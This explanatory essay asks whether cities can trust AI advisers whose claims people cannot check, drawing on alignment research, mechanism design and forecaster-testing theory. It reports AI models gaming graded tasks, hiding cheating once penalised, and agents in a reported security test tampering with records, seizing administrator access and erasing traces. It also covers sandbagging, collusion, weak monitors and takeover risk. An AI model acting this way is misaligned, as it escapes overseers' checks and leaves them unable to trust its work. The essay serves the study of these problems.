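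A penalty can also change what people see without changing what an AI does. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* (2025) reports on an OpenAI study of the model o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers were using that reasoning to detect cheating. When they penalised the model for expressing an intention to cheat there, it went on cheating but stopped mentioning it.

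### Inaccessible information

In 2020, Paul Christiano offered an explanation, based on the idea of inaccessible information, for why an AI would know things that nobody can get it to report reliably. People can train a model to predict what a woman will say next, because they can compare the prediction with what she says. To predict well, the model may build a detailed picture of what she is thinking. But people can't train it in the same way to report her thoughts, because they have nothing to compare the report with.

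Christiano counted information as accessible if people can check it directly, using other accessible information, or get it by transfer. Transfer happens when the simplest model that correctly answers checkable questions also correctly answers some others. For example, a model trained to predict the next day's river levels might also predict next year's. Christiano did not know how far such transfer could be trusted. All other information is inaccessible, though the boundary is fuzzy because some things can be checked only with a lot of work.

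*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem by describing a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. People there train a model on a few hundred days of planetary movements, and it accurately predicts the planets' positions many days ahead. Anyone can check these predictions against the sky, but the predictions do not give people the laws of motion, even if the model uses something equivalent to those laws internally.

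Suppose the city trains a river model to answer questions in words. Training might produce a model that reports what its calculations imply, or one that gives whichever answer it predicts the city's engineers will rate highest. The two give the same answer when the engineers can recognise the truth, but the second scores better when the engineers are wrong. If the engineers misjudge 5 of 100 training questions, the first model gets 95 marks and the second gets 100. Better checking narrows the gap, but even if the engineers judge all 100 questions correctly, the two models tie, and the engineers can't tell from the marks which one they have.

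Christiano suspected that the pleasing model might also be easier to learn. It only has to replace each question with one about what the trainer wants to hear, which the existing machinery can already answer. The honest model needs new machinery to translate its internal workings into words. But the pleasing model has to do more work for each answer, since it often has to find the truth before producing an answer that will please the trainer. Christiano thought this might help honesty but did not know how to use it.

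Competition can make the problem worse. Christiano imagined a company that bases every decision on experiments with easily measured results. It would use up whatever it did not measure, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code, and then fail. People who can ask their AIs only about accessible things might lose to AIs that use everything they know. Such an AI needs only a goal that its training can specify and that influence would help it reach, such as money in an account, rather than an accessible measure of human welfare.

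This claim is stronger than the one about two advisers, and it depends on inaccessible knowledge being decisive in business and politics. Christiano expected it to be decisive, but he presented the whole argument as informal and thought there was a fair chance someone would find a way around it.

### Actions that people cannot follow

When AIs only make claims, a council that can't tell which claim is true can still postpone the vote, choose the cheaper scheme or pick the one that would do less harm if it failed. It has fewer ways to protect itself when an AI acts on its own conclusions. Suppose the city builds the barrier and lets an AI control the gates, dredge the channel and negotiate with towns upstream. The council can read a log of everything the AI does, but it may not know what a thousand small changes to the flow will do to the riverbed, and the log may contain no false statement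 for anyone to catch.

Christiano describes the dilemma with an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it with physics that nobody understands. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse whatever they don't understand and give up many things the AI could do for them.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2022, treats both inspecting a sufficiently powerful AI's outputs and watching its behavior as hopeless. Yudkowsky argued that people understand the world too poorly to judge the effects of an AI's outputs by inspecting them. He also argued that no output simple enough for humans to check completely would be powerful enough to save the world, by which he meant preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Watching the AI's behavior would not be enough either, because an AI that wanted to deceive people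 could choose what they saw.

The claim about checkable outputs does not hold for every kind of work. A mathematical proof can be very hard to find but easy for a simple program to check. For example, someone who has a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does not need to trust the AI that wrote it. No such program exists for a river project. Engineers can verify that a design follows from their assumptions about soil and storms, but the two advisers disagree about those assumptions.

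AI research may soon be hard for people to follow. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano predicts that humans will struggle to follow large parts of AI development and will have to rely on AIs to measure and review other AIs. The reviewers would then have the same opportunities as the advisers, and it would also matter whether they could coordinate with the developers.

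### Models that learn to seek high scores

Christiano returned to these questions in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto in November 2026. By then there was evidence from AI agents that had cheated on tests. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, which published the lectures, one of the main claims is that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising cheating sometimes teaches the models to cheat more cleverly, according to the same summary.

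Much of this comes from how developers train models to solve problems. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* describes the usual method, in which a model attempts a task hundreds of times and a program checks only the final answers. Training then strengthens every step of every attempt that got the answer right, so it rewards a successful cheat as much as honest work. This is the argument from identical observations, applied to training instead of to customers' business.

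Penalties help with the cheating that people can detect. Suppose that 60 of 100 successful attempts are honest, 30 contain visible cheating and 10 contain hidden cheating. If the developer rejects the 30, honest work rises from 60 to 86 per cent of the rewarded attempts, and hidden cheating rises from 10 to 14 per cent. But if the task is impossible to do honestly, the only attempts left to reward are those with hidden cheating. The penalty then teaches the model to cheat without getting caught, as Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) describes in its report on the first lecture.

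Christiano's main example in that lecture was a security test at OpenAI in July 2026. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), the agents tampered with records, attacked Hugging Face (a platform where developers share AI models), and gained administrator access to the system running their evaluation. MeteoWeb's *Il rischio di un controllo da parte dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) adds that many of them erased traces of what they had done. The agents tampered in order to get good marks.

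When asked about the great storm, an adviser of this kind would say whatever the council was likely to reward, even if the adviser had no stake in the flood defence. If the council members already favoured a barrier, the adviser would give them good reasons to build one. Bad advice therefore does not require the hidden gain in the fourth step of the argument. It can arise whenever the adviser cares about approval and that approval no longer depends on whether the advice is true.

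In the lectures, Christiano also argued that there is a high risk of AI taking control of the world within three years, but said that any number attached to that claim would be a subjective opinion. Spider's Web points out that AIs have been seen gaming tests, whereas a takeover would require them to hide their intentions for a long time, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The narrower claim about advisers requires only that a model give pleasing answers that nobody can check.

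Newer models cheat less on tests designed to catch them. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which placed AI agents in 25 scenarios where they could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 per cent of the time, and models from several other developers cheated 10 per cent of the time or more. So developers can do a lot to reduce cheating that they know how to detect. The figures don't measure how often the models cheat in ways that Gray Swan would miss. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

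### Does unrewarded honesty mean dishonesty?

The argument from identical observations shows that rewards don't favour honesty on questions nobody can check, but not that the AIs will be dishonest. People often tell the truth when they could safely lie, and an AI might too, if something other than the reward made it honest. The conclusion that advisers will deceive their principals requires a further premise about what the advisers want. Bensinger and colleagues hold such a premise, that superintelligent AI will very likely have the wrong goals, but they need separate arguments for it.

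One argument for expecting AIs to scheme is that there may be many more goals that would lead an AI to fake good behaviour in training than goals that would make it sincere, so training will probably produce a fake. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* rejects this counting argument, but notes that rejecting it does not prove scheming is impossible. Training favours some models over others that would get the same marks, rather than picking among them at random, and nobody yet knows how to predict which it will favour.

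Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* illustrates the gap with a story. Decker, an economics blogger, had compared alignment to aviation safety, where engineers fix each fault as tests or crashes reveal it. In the story, he is enslaved by demons who are mostly less intelligent than he is and far slower. They beat him for mistakes and escape attempts, so he learns to avoid both. He also learns that flattery and passable work keep them happy. The demons conclude that he is safe and plan to make a million copies of him and give the copies magical powers.

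The demons' punishments have not made Decker loyal. But he already wanted to leave when he arrived in Hell, whereas an AI gets whatever goals it has from training. The comparison with aviation is also imperfect, because engineers know when an aeroplane has crashed, but a city may never learn that it built the wrong flood defence.

Experiments can partly answer whether honesty spreads from questions people can check to ones they can't. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) discusses two studies that point in different directions. In one, from 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved AI to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general. For instance, it advised a bored user to try taking expired medicines. Some safety researchers, including Yudkowsky, thought this might be good news, because if one bad habit can spread so widely, a few good ones might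 too. An AI that learned honesty on questions people can check might then be honest on the rest.

In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed graded tasks they could find, and it learned to cheat readily. Yet on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things only when they told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

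This result is reassuring about AIs that have learned to cheat on tests, but less so about markets. If a model can limit its bad behaviour to graded tasks, it may also be able to limit its good behaviour to questions that people check. An adviser competing for customers is also graded much of the time, through ratings, renewals and sales. The study did not test whether a model treats a paying customer as a grader.

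Even a model that wants high scores may not go to extremes to get them. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) lists several milder possibilities. An AI might collect its reward and lose interest in controlling anything further, or it might decide that the risks are too great. People might also notice the problem while they can still fix it, which is the only one of these possibilities that depends on human checking.

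MIRI published Yudkowsky's list of difficulties with a statement that none of them is impossible to solve given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but Yudkowsky argued that people would get neither.

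## The case for designed rules and an early start

People who favour designed rules hope that rules and trusted AIs set up now will keep working after people can no longer judge the advisers. They do not count on having a hundred years or unlimited retries.

### Guardian Angels

In the online exchange behind the flood example, the hopeful commenter called the AI representatives "Guardian Angels" and expected them to take over decision-making for individuals and groups. Someone asked what would keep the Angels loyal. They would have to either share their principals' goals or always gain more by serving their principals than by exploiting them.

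The commenter thought a mixture of the two could work, and that even Angels who hated their principal might behave if they watched one another. When one Angel acted against the principal, the others would report it and supply proof. The principal would reward those that reported it, punish any that had provably kept quiet, and delete the offender. The commenter acknowledged that this works only if the Angels find it hard to coordinate. The principal must also be able to follow the proof, so the scheme protects a city better from an Angel that steals money than from one that lies about a distant storm.

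*Guardian Angels*, a 2026 essay by the writer Gwern, uses the same name for a more specific design. Each person would have an AI that imitates that person's values and preferences instead of playing an assistant. It would keep learning from its owner's corrections, work on the owner's behalf and screen incoming messages for manipulation. Gwern calls this a weak solution to the principal-agent problem, because it makes the principal and the agent as nearly identical as possible.

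A resident of the estuary could test such a twin by comparing its choices with her own. The test might show that it correctly predicts how much she would pay to save the salt marsh. But whether the embankments will hold doesn't depend on her values, and a twin that thinks as she does would need advice from a more capable AI to judge that, just as she does. Gwern accepts that the twins cannot solve the larger problems of AI alignment and offers them as one part of a society's defences.

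### The eight-year-old employer

Holden Karnofsky describes a similar hope in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on Cold Takes, using an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no résumés, references or trusted guardian to rely on. Some candidates want to help, some want to please the child in the short run, and some want to take the money. The child might choose well by having the candidates criticise one another. If their criticisms came down to basic facts, the child would only have to check those.

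Karnofsky suggests giving the critics different incentives from the AIs they criticise. An AI that hoped to exploit weaknesses in computer systems might keep quiet about those it found, but one that earned nothing unless it reported a weakness its rivals had missed would have much more reason to speak up. The city could likewise pay one AI only for faults in the barrier plan that city engineers can confirm.

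He also gives reasons why this might fail. The AIs might coordinate against the humans. The child might be unable to tell who is right when one adult accuses another of deception, a difficulty that debate between AIs is meant to overcome. And methods that worked on early AIs might stop working on later ones without anyone noticing. Karnofsky thought the most likely cause of this would be people moving too fast.

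### Passing trust to the next generation

An early start helps only if people's trust in the first AIs can carry over to later ones. A Guardian Angel built in 2026 will soon be less capable than the AIs it has to deal with. Its owner will need to replace it, and may have to rely on it to judge the replacement.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a chain of this kind in AI research. Agent 0 and human researchers estimate the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, Agent 1 joins the team that assesses Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the one before it, so that the earlier agent can still judge it.

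Small risks add up along such a chain. If each handover has an independent 2 per cent chance of an undetected failure, the chance that twenty in a row succeed is about 67 per cent (0.98 to the power of 20). The researchers may also underestimate the risk at each step. If they run ten studies that would each miss a scheming agent 30 per cent of the time, and the misses are independent, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared assumption about how agents behave is false and makes all ten studies fail, the chance that they all miss the agent is at least 5 per cent.

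Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no agent tries to sabotage the research. Because the agents learn from human approval, their remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Later results expose such errors in most sciences, but in this research a mistaken assessment could lead people to release a dangerous AI before anyone discovered the mistake.

Some errors spread more than others. If the city's Angel misjudges how far the ground will sink, the engineers find out by spring. If the Angel helps write the test for its successor and leaves out one kind of dishonesty, a successor that is dishonest in that way can still pass, and then help write the next test. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same problem when research agents start devising their own measures of alignment, because any flaw in a measure affects all the later work that relies on it.

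*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes in its model that alignment drifts much faster when AIs do the checking than when humans do, because a checker trained on similar data to the AI it checks tends to accept the same plausible falsehoods. The paper does not measure this difference.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers a tower of AIs in which each supervises the one below and can also rewrite itself. It argues that no general procedure can decide whether a supervisor's verdicts will survive its next rewrite, so certifying each stage separately doesn't provide a lasting guarantee. This kind of result rules out a method that works for every possible AI, but people might still be able to verify a particular AI they designed to be easy to check.

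One experiment gives this hope some support. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The training raised that version's score on Petri, an automated auditing tool, close to the 72 per cent that the released Opus 4.8 scores after Anthropic's full alignment training. So one AI can do much of the work of aligning another, at least where a test for the failures exists. The paper warns that some failures have no test, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to justify one, and that these could become dangerous in later models.

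*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends recording where each piece of evidence came from and testing whether oversight still works after each change to the way AIs improve their successors. Such records would help reviewers notice that ten studies rest on the same assumption, but only if someone had written that assumption down.

### Rules that work without trust

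Good rules can sometimes make agents' goals matter less. In *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) give an example from stock exchanges. Many exchanges process orders one at a time, and the earliest order at a given price goes first, so traders spend money to be a few milliseconds faster than their rivals. An exchange can instead collect all the orders that arrive within a short interval and treat them as simultaneous. This removes most of the advantage of speed, even though the traders still want profit as much as before.

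Inverso and colleagues conclude that well-aligned agents may not be enough if a market's rules reward bad conduct. They want designers to state the rules in formal logic so they can prove some properties in advance, such as that the exchange always follows its own order of priority. But an exchange can remove the race for speed because it records when each order arrived, whereas the city has no comparable record of which adviser is honest.

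Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study what a designer of rules can achieve without knowing what an AI wants or can do. They call the combination of an AI's preferences, beliefs, possible actions and sources of information its type. The designer first commits to a set of rules. The AI then reports its type, which in practice could mean taking tests or building up a record during a trial period. It receives a recommended plan under these rules, learns something about the world, and acts.

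Its reward is *r*(*t*, *a*, *θ*), where *t* is the type it reported, *a* is its action and *θ* is the true state of the world. A reward of minus infinity stands for a ban on an action.

An AI that can model a river can deliberately fail a test of river modelling, but an AI that can't model one has no way to pass. The designer therefore has to worry about AIs understating their abilities, but not about AIs overstating them.

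The framework's first result is a version of the revelation principle, which says that a simple set of rules can achieve anything a complicated set of tests, messages and rewards can. Under the simple rules, the designer asks the AI for its type and tells it what to do, with rewards that make it best for the AI to answer honestly and obey. The designer can find these rules by working out how each type of AI would respond to the complicated ones. The simple rules then give each type that reports honestly the same treatment it would have obtained by scheming under the complicated rules, so it has nothing to gain by lying. The rewards must also deter an AI from combining two kinds of misconduct, such as pretending to be weak and then disobeying.

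The principle shows where to look for good rules, but it doesn't show that any exist. It also shows only that honesty is an equilibrium, and there may be others.

When the designer can observe both the action and the state, it can set a price on every combination of the two and get the best result the AI can deliver. In the flood case, the state *θ* includes how each defence would perform in the great storm, which the city may not learn for sixty years. Until then, the council can't use a rule that depends on *θ*. Some of the examples that Bergemann and colleagues work through don't need *θ*.

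### AIs that hide their ability

The first example concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. An AI sets the height *a* of the barrier's gates on a scale from 0 to 1. The right height *θ* depends on the tide, and every height is equally likely to be right. The city's loss is (*a* − *θ*)², so large errors are much worse than small ones. The AI's loss is (*a* − *θ* − *b*)², which is smallest when the gates are higher than they should be by *b*, the AI's bias.

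The city can set a cap on the height. A low cap limits the effect of the bias but also stops the AI from responding properly to a high tide. The best cap is 1 − *b*, or the AI's own maximum height if that is lower. For example, an AI with a bias of 0.2 should get a cap of 0.8.

If the more capable AIs are also the less biased ones, the city can give higher caps to those that pass harder tests. The capable AIs have no reason to fail on purpose and the less capable ones can't pass, so the city does as well as if it had known every AI's ability and bias from the start.

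If the more capable AIs are more biased, the city would want to give them the lower cap, but they would then fail the test on purpose to get the higher one. Testing therefore doesn't help the city, which can do no better than a single cap for everyone. If half the AIs have a bias of 0.2, half have a bias of 0.4, and all can exceed the cap, the best cap is 1 − √0.1, or about 0.68. An AI known to have the average bias of 0.3 would get a cap of 0.7, so uncertainty about bias is a reason for the city to be slightly stricter.

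These caps depend only on test results and actions, so they would work even if nobody ever learned which height was right. But the city must know how bias varies with ability, and a test of ability does not reveal that.

### Scoring AIs against each other

Another example uses one AI's report to score another's, an idea related to peer prediction. Two AIs inspect different stretches of ground before a city decides whether to build an embankment. The ground is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If it is sound, both AIs find firm ground. If it is unsound, exactly one of them finds a soft patch, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. The city wants to build only on sound ground, but both AIs want it to build either way.

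The rules cancel each AI's gain from building and pay it a multiple of the following score, which depends on both reports.

| An AI's own report | The other reports firm | The other reports soft |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Soft | 1 | −1 |

An AI that found firm ground thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other did too. If the other reports honestly, this AI expects 5/9 for telling the truth and 1/3 for lying. An AI that found a soft patch knows that the other found firm ground, so it gets 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying. Each AI therefore does best by telling the truth if the other does, and the city doesn't have to wait for a flood to find out whether the ground was sound.

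Bergemann and colleagues prove that rules of this kind can produce any behaviour the AIs are capable of, provided that AIs of different types hold different beliefs about their peers and that rewards can be as large as necessary. But in general, the part of the reward that cancels an AI's own interest can depend on *θ*. In the embankment example it doesn't, because the AIs want to build no matter what the ground is like. If they gained from building only when a storm later destroyed the embankment, the city could not work out how much to cancel until the storm came. So the general method does not work if nobody ever learns *θ*, although some special cases do.

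The city also has to know how often the AIs' findings agree, and the AIs must not collude. If both agreed to always report firm ground, each would score 7/9, while honesty would earn an average of 2/3. Either AI could gain by breaking the agreement, but the rules don't guarantee that either would break it. Bergemann and colleagues leave collusion to future work.

In another example, each AI's reward depends on what the other does. Two AIs build embankments on opposite banks, and both know the right height. One wants to build 20 centimetres too high and the other 20 centimetres too low. The city knows only that their biases are equal and opposite. Without special rewards, each misses by 20 centimetres. But if each loses reward equal to 4.5 times the squared difference between the two heights, in metres, each misses by only 2 centimetres. A larger penalty reduces the error further.

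This works because the remaining difference reveals how biased the AIs are, and the penalty offsets the biases. When the biases are not exactly opposite, the formula is more complicated, but it still uses only the difference between the two actions. It never uses *θ*, so it works even if nobody learns the right height. But the city must know how the two AIs' biases are related. If both wanted to build 20 centimetres too high, they would agree, incur no penalty and do so. Competition does not correct a shared bias, as with the two medical AIs that had the same sponsor.

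### A weak monitor for a strong AI

In the last example, a weaker AI, the monitor, supervises a stronger one. The strong AI sets the gates and knows the right height. The monitor doesn't know the right height, but it can tell how biased the strong AI is, perhaps by reading its written reasoning. The monitor is also biased. The city can let the monitor approve or reject the strong AI's involvement, limit the permitted heights, or set the strong AI's rewards.

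Giving the monitor more power is not always better for the city. Suppose the monitor wants the gates 0.1 too high, and the strong AI either has no bias or wants them 0.3 too high. A monitor that controls the rewards can cancel the strong AI's bias, but will replace it with its own. Letting the monitor control the rewards is best for the city only if the chance that the strong AI is biased exceeds about 12 per cent. Below about 9 per cent, simple approval is best, and in between, limits on the height are best.

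Bergemann and colleagues then design a menu of reward schedules that removes both biases. The monitor names the strong AI's bias, and the matching schedule cancels it. Each schedule also permits two absurd heights, such as 1.8 and −0.8, with rewards set so that the strong AI would choose one of them only if the monitor has named the wrong bias.

If the true bias is 0.3, the monitor might say 0.2, so that the strong AI sets the gates 0.1 too high, just as the monitor wants. But whenever the right height was above 0.9, the strong AI would jump to 1.8. The monitor's expected loss would rise from 0.01 to about 0.056, so the monitor does better by telling the truth. The city only needs to know an upper limit on the monitor's bias, not its exact size.

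None of these rewards depends on *θ*, so this result also holds if the state never becomes known. But the monitor must read the strong AI's bias correctly, and the city must be willing to carry out its threat. If the monitor lied, the city would have to let the strong AI do something absurd with the gates, possibly during a storm.

### What the rules need people to know

The rules for caps, coupled rewards and monitors assume that the AI already knows the right action and wants to come close to it, which is why they may seem to escape the argument that identical observations earn identical rewards. The rewards correct an error in what the AI wants, and its own preferences supply the rest of the incentive to be honest. An adviser that cared only about the council's approval would not want to be near the right answer. With rewards that ignore *θ*, the council could at best leave it indifferent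 between honest and dishonest advice. The framework would then count honesty as an equilibrium, but dishonesty would be just as good for the adviser.

Each rule also requires the city to know about the AIs instead of the river. Depending on the rule, the city must know how bias varies with ability, how often two AIs' findings agree, how the AIs' biases are related, or how biased a monitor could be. People can best measure these things while they can still check the AIs' answers, which is a good reason to start early. But the measurements would describe the AIs of that time, and somebody would have to show that they still held for later AIs.

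### Closed markets with auditors

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose rules for a whole economy of agents. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of more limited agents that buy one another's services. Testing each agent separately could then miss what the network can do. The researchers want these agents to trade in "sandboxes", markets with controlled borders.

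*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies such markets by whether somebody designed them and how easily things pass in and out. By default, a market would emerge unplanned, with open borders. Tomašev and colleagues prefer a designed market with closed or partly closed borders. A fully closed market would be safer but less useful, since an adviser with no effect outside it could not help the city build a flood defence. They therefore favour a few monitored gates, with a person approving any action that affects the outside world.

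Inside the market, every agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. A ledger that nobody can alter would record its transactions and decisions. Agents would build reputations, and those that breached trust would quickly lose access. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would forfeit if an independent AI overseer verified that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Trading would automatically slow or stop when activity became abnormal. Outside the market, there would be liability law, insurance and licensed auditors.

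A bond ensures that a delayed penalty can be collected even if the developer has gone out of business. But it is expensive for honest advisers, because a developer today discounts money returned in sixty years as heavily as a penalty due in sixty years. Unless the account pays enough interest, an honest adviser loses almost as much as a dishonest one.

The proposal also assumes that the auditors can recognise misconduct. Almost any auditor could act if the ledger showed that an adviser ran 100 storm simulations and billed for 10,000, but the ledger would not show whether the adviser believed its own forecast. To decide who should get the bond, the overseer would have to understand the river about as well as the adviser does, and the council would have to trust the overseer instead of the adviser. The same problem applies to the AI judges that would decide whether an agent had completed a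 complex task and should be paid.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that a very capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve its actions. They think weaker AIs may be able to oversee stronger ones, but say this needs more research. They want independent bodies to provide the AI judges, and they rely on many layers of defence whose failures are largely unrelated. They note that powerful people, or the AIs themselves, might capture the central bodies that run the market and use the safeguards for their own ends.

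The city could test its auditors before it had to depend on them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI to help hide errors in a body of research and another team try to find them. The city's engineers could similarly hide faults in a river model and count how many each auditor catches. This would test the auditors only on faults that the engineers could recognise themselves.

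## Can a track record show which adviser to trust?

The city could judge its advisers by their track records, comparing their past claims with outcomes that have since become known, as people do with weather forecasters. In the online exchange about the two disagreeing AIs, a defender of markets noted that AI models were already earning reputations this way.

### Searching for an earlier disagreement

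Two AIs that disagree about the distant future may also disagree about something sooner, and someone in the exchange suggested finding it by searching the dates in between. Suppose the AIs agree about the estuary today but disagree about what it will be like in sixty years. The council asks both what they expect in thirty years. If their answers differ, it asks about fifteen years, and if they agree, it asks about forty-five. Each question halves the interval, so six questions narrow sixty years to less than one. The council then knows roughly when the forecasts start to differ, and can wait until that date to see which AI was right.

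The search finds this date but can't make it come sooner. The objector replied that it might be five years away, with nothing to check in the meantime.

Suppose one AI thinks the embankments will fail in a 200-year flood, the other thinks they will hold, and the two agree about everything else. The first AI then puts the chance of failure at about 0.1 per cent within three months, 2.5 per cent within five years and 26 per cent within sixty. The second puts it at zero for all three periods. Their short-term forecasts differ, but by too little to help anyone decide which AI to trust. The council would learn nothing about which AI is right from five years without a great flood, because both gave the same chance of that happening.

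The search is more useful when the cause of a distant failure has measurable effects early on. If one AI predicts that the embankments will fail because the clay under them will keep sinking, it should also predict more sinking in the first winter than its rival does. But if the weakness matters only under a load that the ground has never carried, the two AIs can predict the same gauge readings until the storm arrives.

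It also helps if the disagreement is about many places at once. Suppose the AIs disagree about a type of embankment that stands on 300 rivers, which flood independently. The chance that at least one river has a 200-year flood within a year is 78 per cent, so the council could soon learn from a flood elsewhere. Floods elsewhere would teach it nothing if the AIs disagreed about a layer of silt found only in its own estuary. Unlike an honest adviser, a dishonest one can choose what to disagree about, so it can limit its false claims to conditions that exist nowhere else.

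Finding a good early test also takes skill. The person who proposed the search thought in 2025 that language models were bad at it. Competition should help, since an adviser telling the truth gains by pointing the council to a test that is easy to run and that its rival would fail.

### How ignorant forecasters pass tests

Telling an expert from a charlatan is hard, even with many outcomes to judge by. In the theory of testing experts, an expert knows the true probabilities of events and a charlatan doesn't. The tester knows nothing about the subject and sees only forecasts and outcomes.

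One natural test is calibration. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts whether unemployment will rise. When the forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance of a rise, unemployment should rise about 40 per cent of the time. Someone who knows the true probabilities will pass this test in the long run. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone who knows nothing can also pass, whatever happens.

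The charlatan does this by choosing at random between neighbouring forecasts. Suppose the charlatan forecasts rain in steps of 10 per cent and keeps a tally for each step. It has rained too often on days with a 40 per cent forecast and too rarely on days with a 50 per cent forecast, so the charlatan picks between 40 and 50 at random. If it rains, the tally gets worse if the forecast was 40 and better if it was 50. A dry day does the reverse. With the right odds these effects roughly cancel, whatever the weather does. It can't rain too rarely after a forecast of 0 or too often after a forecast of 100, so the charlatan can always find either a neighbouring pair like this or a tally that is exactly right. In the long run every forecast ends up close to the observed frequency, even though the charlatan has learned nothing about the weather.

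Cleverer tests often fail as well. *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that a false expert can pass many of the tests that rarely reject correct forecasts. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) traces the problem to the fact that if nature picks the true probabilities by lottery, the result is just another set of probabilities. For instance, if nature picks at random between a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, a single toss comes up heads half the time. A test that rarely rejects correct forecasts must usually pass an expert who forecasts these combined probabilities, so a false expert has a good reply to any lottery nature might use. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that there is one way of choosing forecasts at random that will probably pass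 the test, whatever nature does.

Some tests of a single expert avoid this problem. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed one that rarely rejects the true probabilities and that a charlatan can't reliably pass by randomising. Their 2008 paper shows that such tests must use predictions that depend on data nobody has seen yet. The city would have to ask what the adviser would forecast for next winter if this winter turned out wet or if it turned out dry, and so on for later winters. Ten winters that can each go two ways require 1,023 forecasts, which an AI could easily produce, though they would be a lot of work for an engineer.

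### Comparing two forecasters

A city with two advisers can test them against each other. Feinberg and Stewart propose looking at all the periods in which one forecaster said 40 per cent and the other said 30 per cent. The observed frequency can't match both forecasts, so if there are enough of these periods, at least one forecaster will fail. A true expert passes this "cross-calibration" test no matter what the rivals do. If a true expert is present, a false one fails except under a set of true probabilities that is small in a topological sense, though not necessarily unlikely.

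Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove a similar result for a test based on reputation. The test can identify which of two experts is informed, to any desired precision and in a fixed, finite time. The charlatan's trick stops working because the rival knows the actual probabilities of events, not just how likely nature was to select each possible set of probabilities.

To compare two forecasters, people usually multiply together the probabilities each gave to what actually happened, then divide one product by the other. Suppose it rains on 80 per cent of days. A forecaster who always says 80 per cent will typically need about 24 days to lead one who always says 50 per cent by 99 to 1. The same lead over one who always says 79 per cent will take about 15,000 days. That delay often does little harm, because forecasts so close together usually lead to the same action.

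Comparing advisers' track records shows which one is better, but the better one may still not be good enough to trust. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives the example of a place where the chance of rain is 50 per cent. One forecaster always says 60 per cent and the other always says 10. Both are wrong, but the comparison should come to favour the first, whose forecast is closer.

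Comparing forecasters is also less reliable when neither knows anything. Sandroni and Olszewski (2009) proved in *Manipulability of Comparative Tests* that two ignorant experts can independently pass a comparative test, even if the tester has unlimited data. Feinberg and Stewart offer a stricter test that two false experts will almost never pass together, but it also fails some true experts.

All these comparisons need forecasters who disagree about events that people later observe. If two AIs give the same probability to every checkable event, their products stay equal however long the city keeps score. So the theory supports the objector when the AIs agree on everything checkable.

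### Paying for the difference

The city could also use money to make charlatans stay away. The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn most by reporting their true probabilities. A common one is the Brier score. On the scale used by Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, a forecast *p* scores −2(1 − *p*)² if the event happens and −2*p*² if it doesn't. If the true chance is 0.8, a forecast *p* scores on average

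−0.32 − 2(*p* − 0.8)²,

which is highest when *p* is 0.8.

Barreras and Riascos pay each of two experts their own score minus the rival's, plus a small sum *ε*. The table gives the average result for an expert who correctly says 0.8, when *ε* is 0.05.

| Rival's forecast | Average lead per event | Average pay per event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 0.79 | 0.0002 | 0.0502 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.05 |

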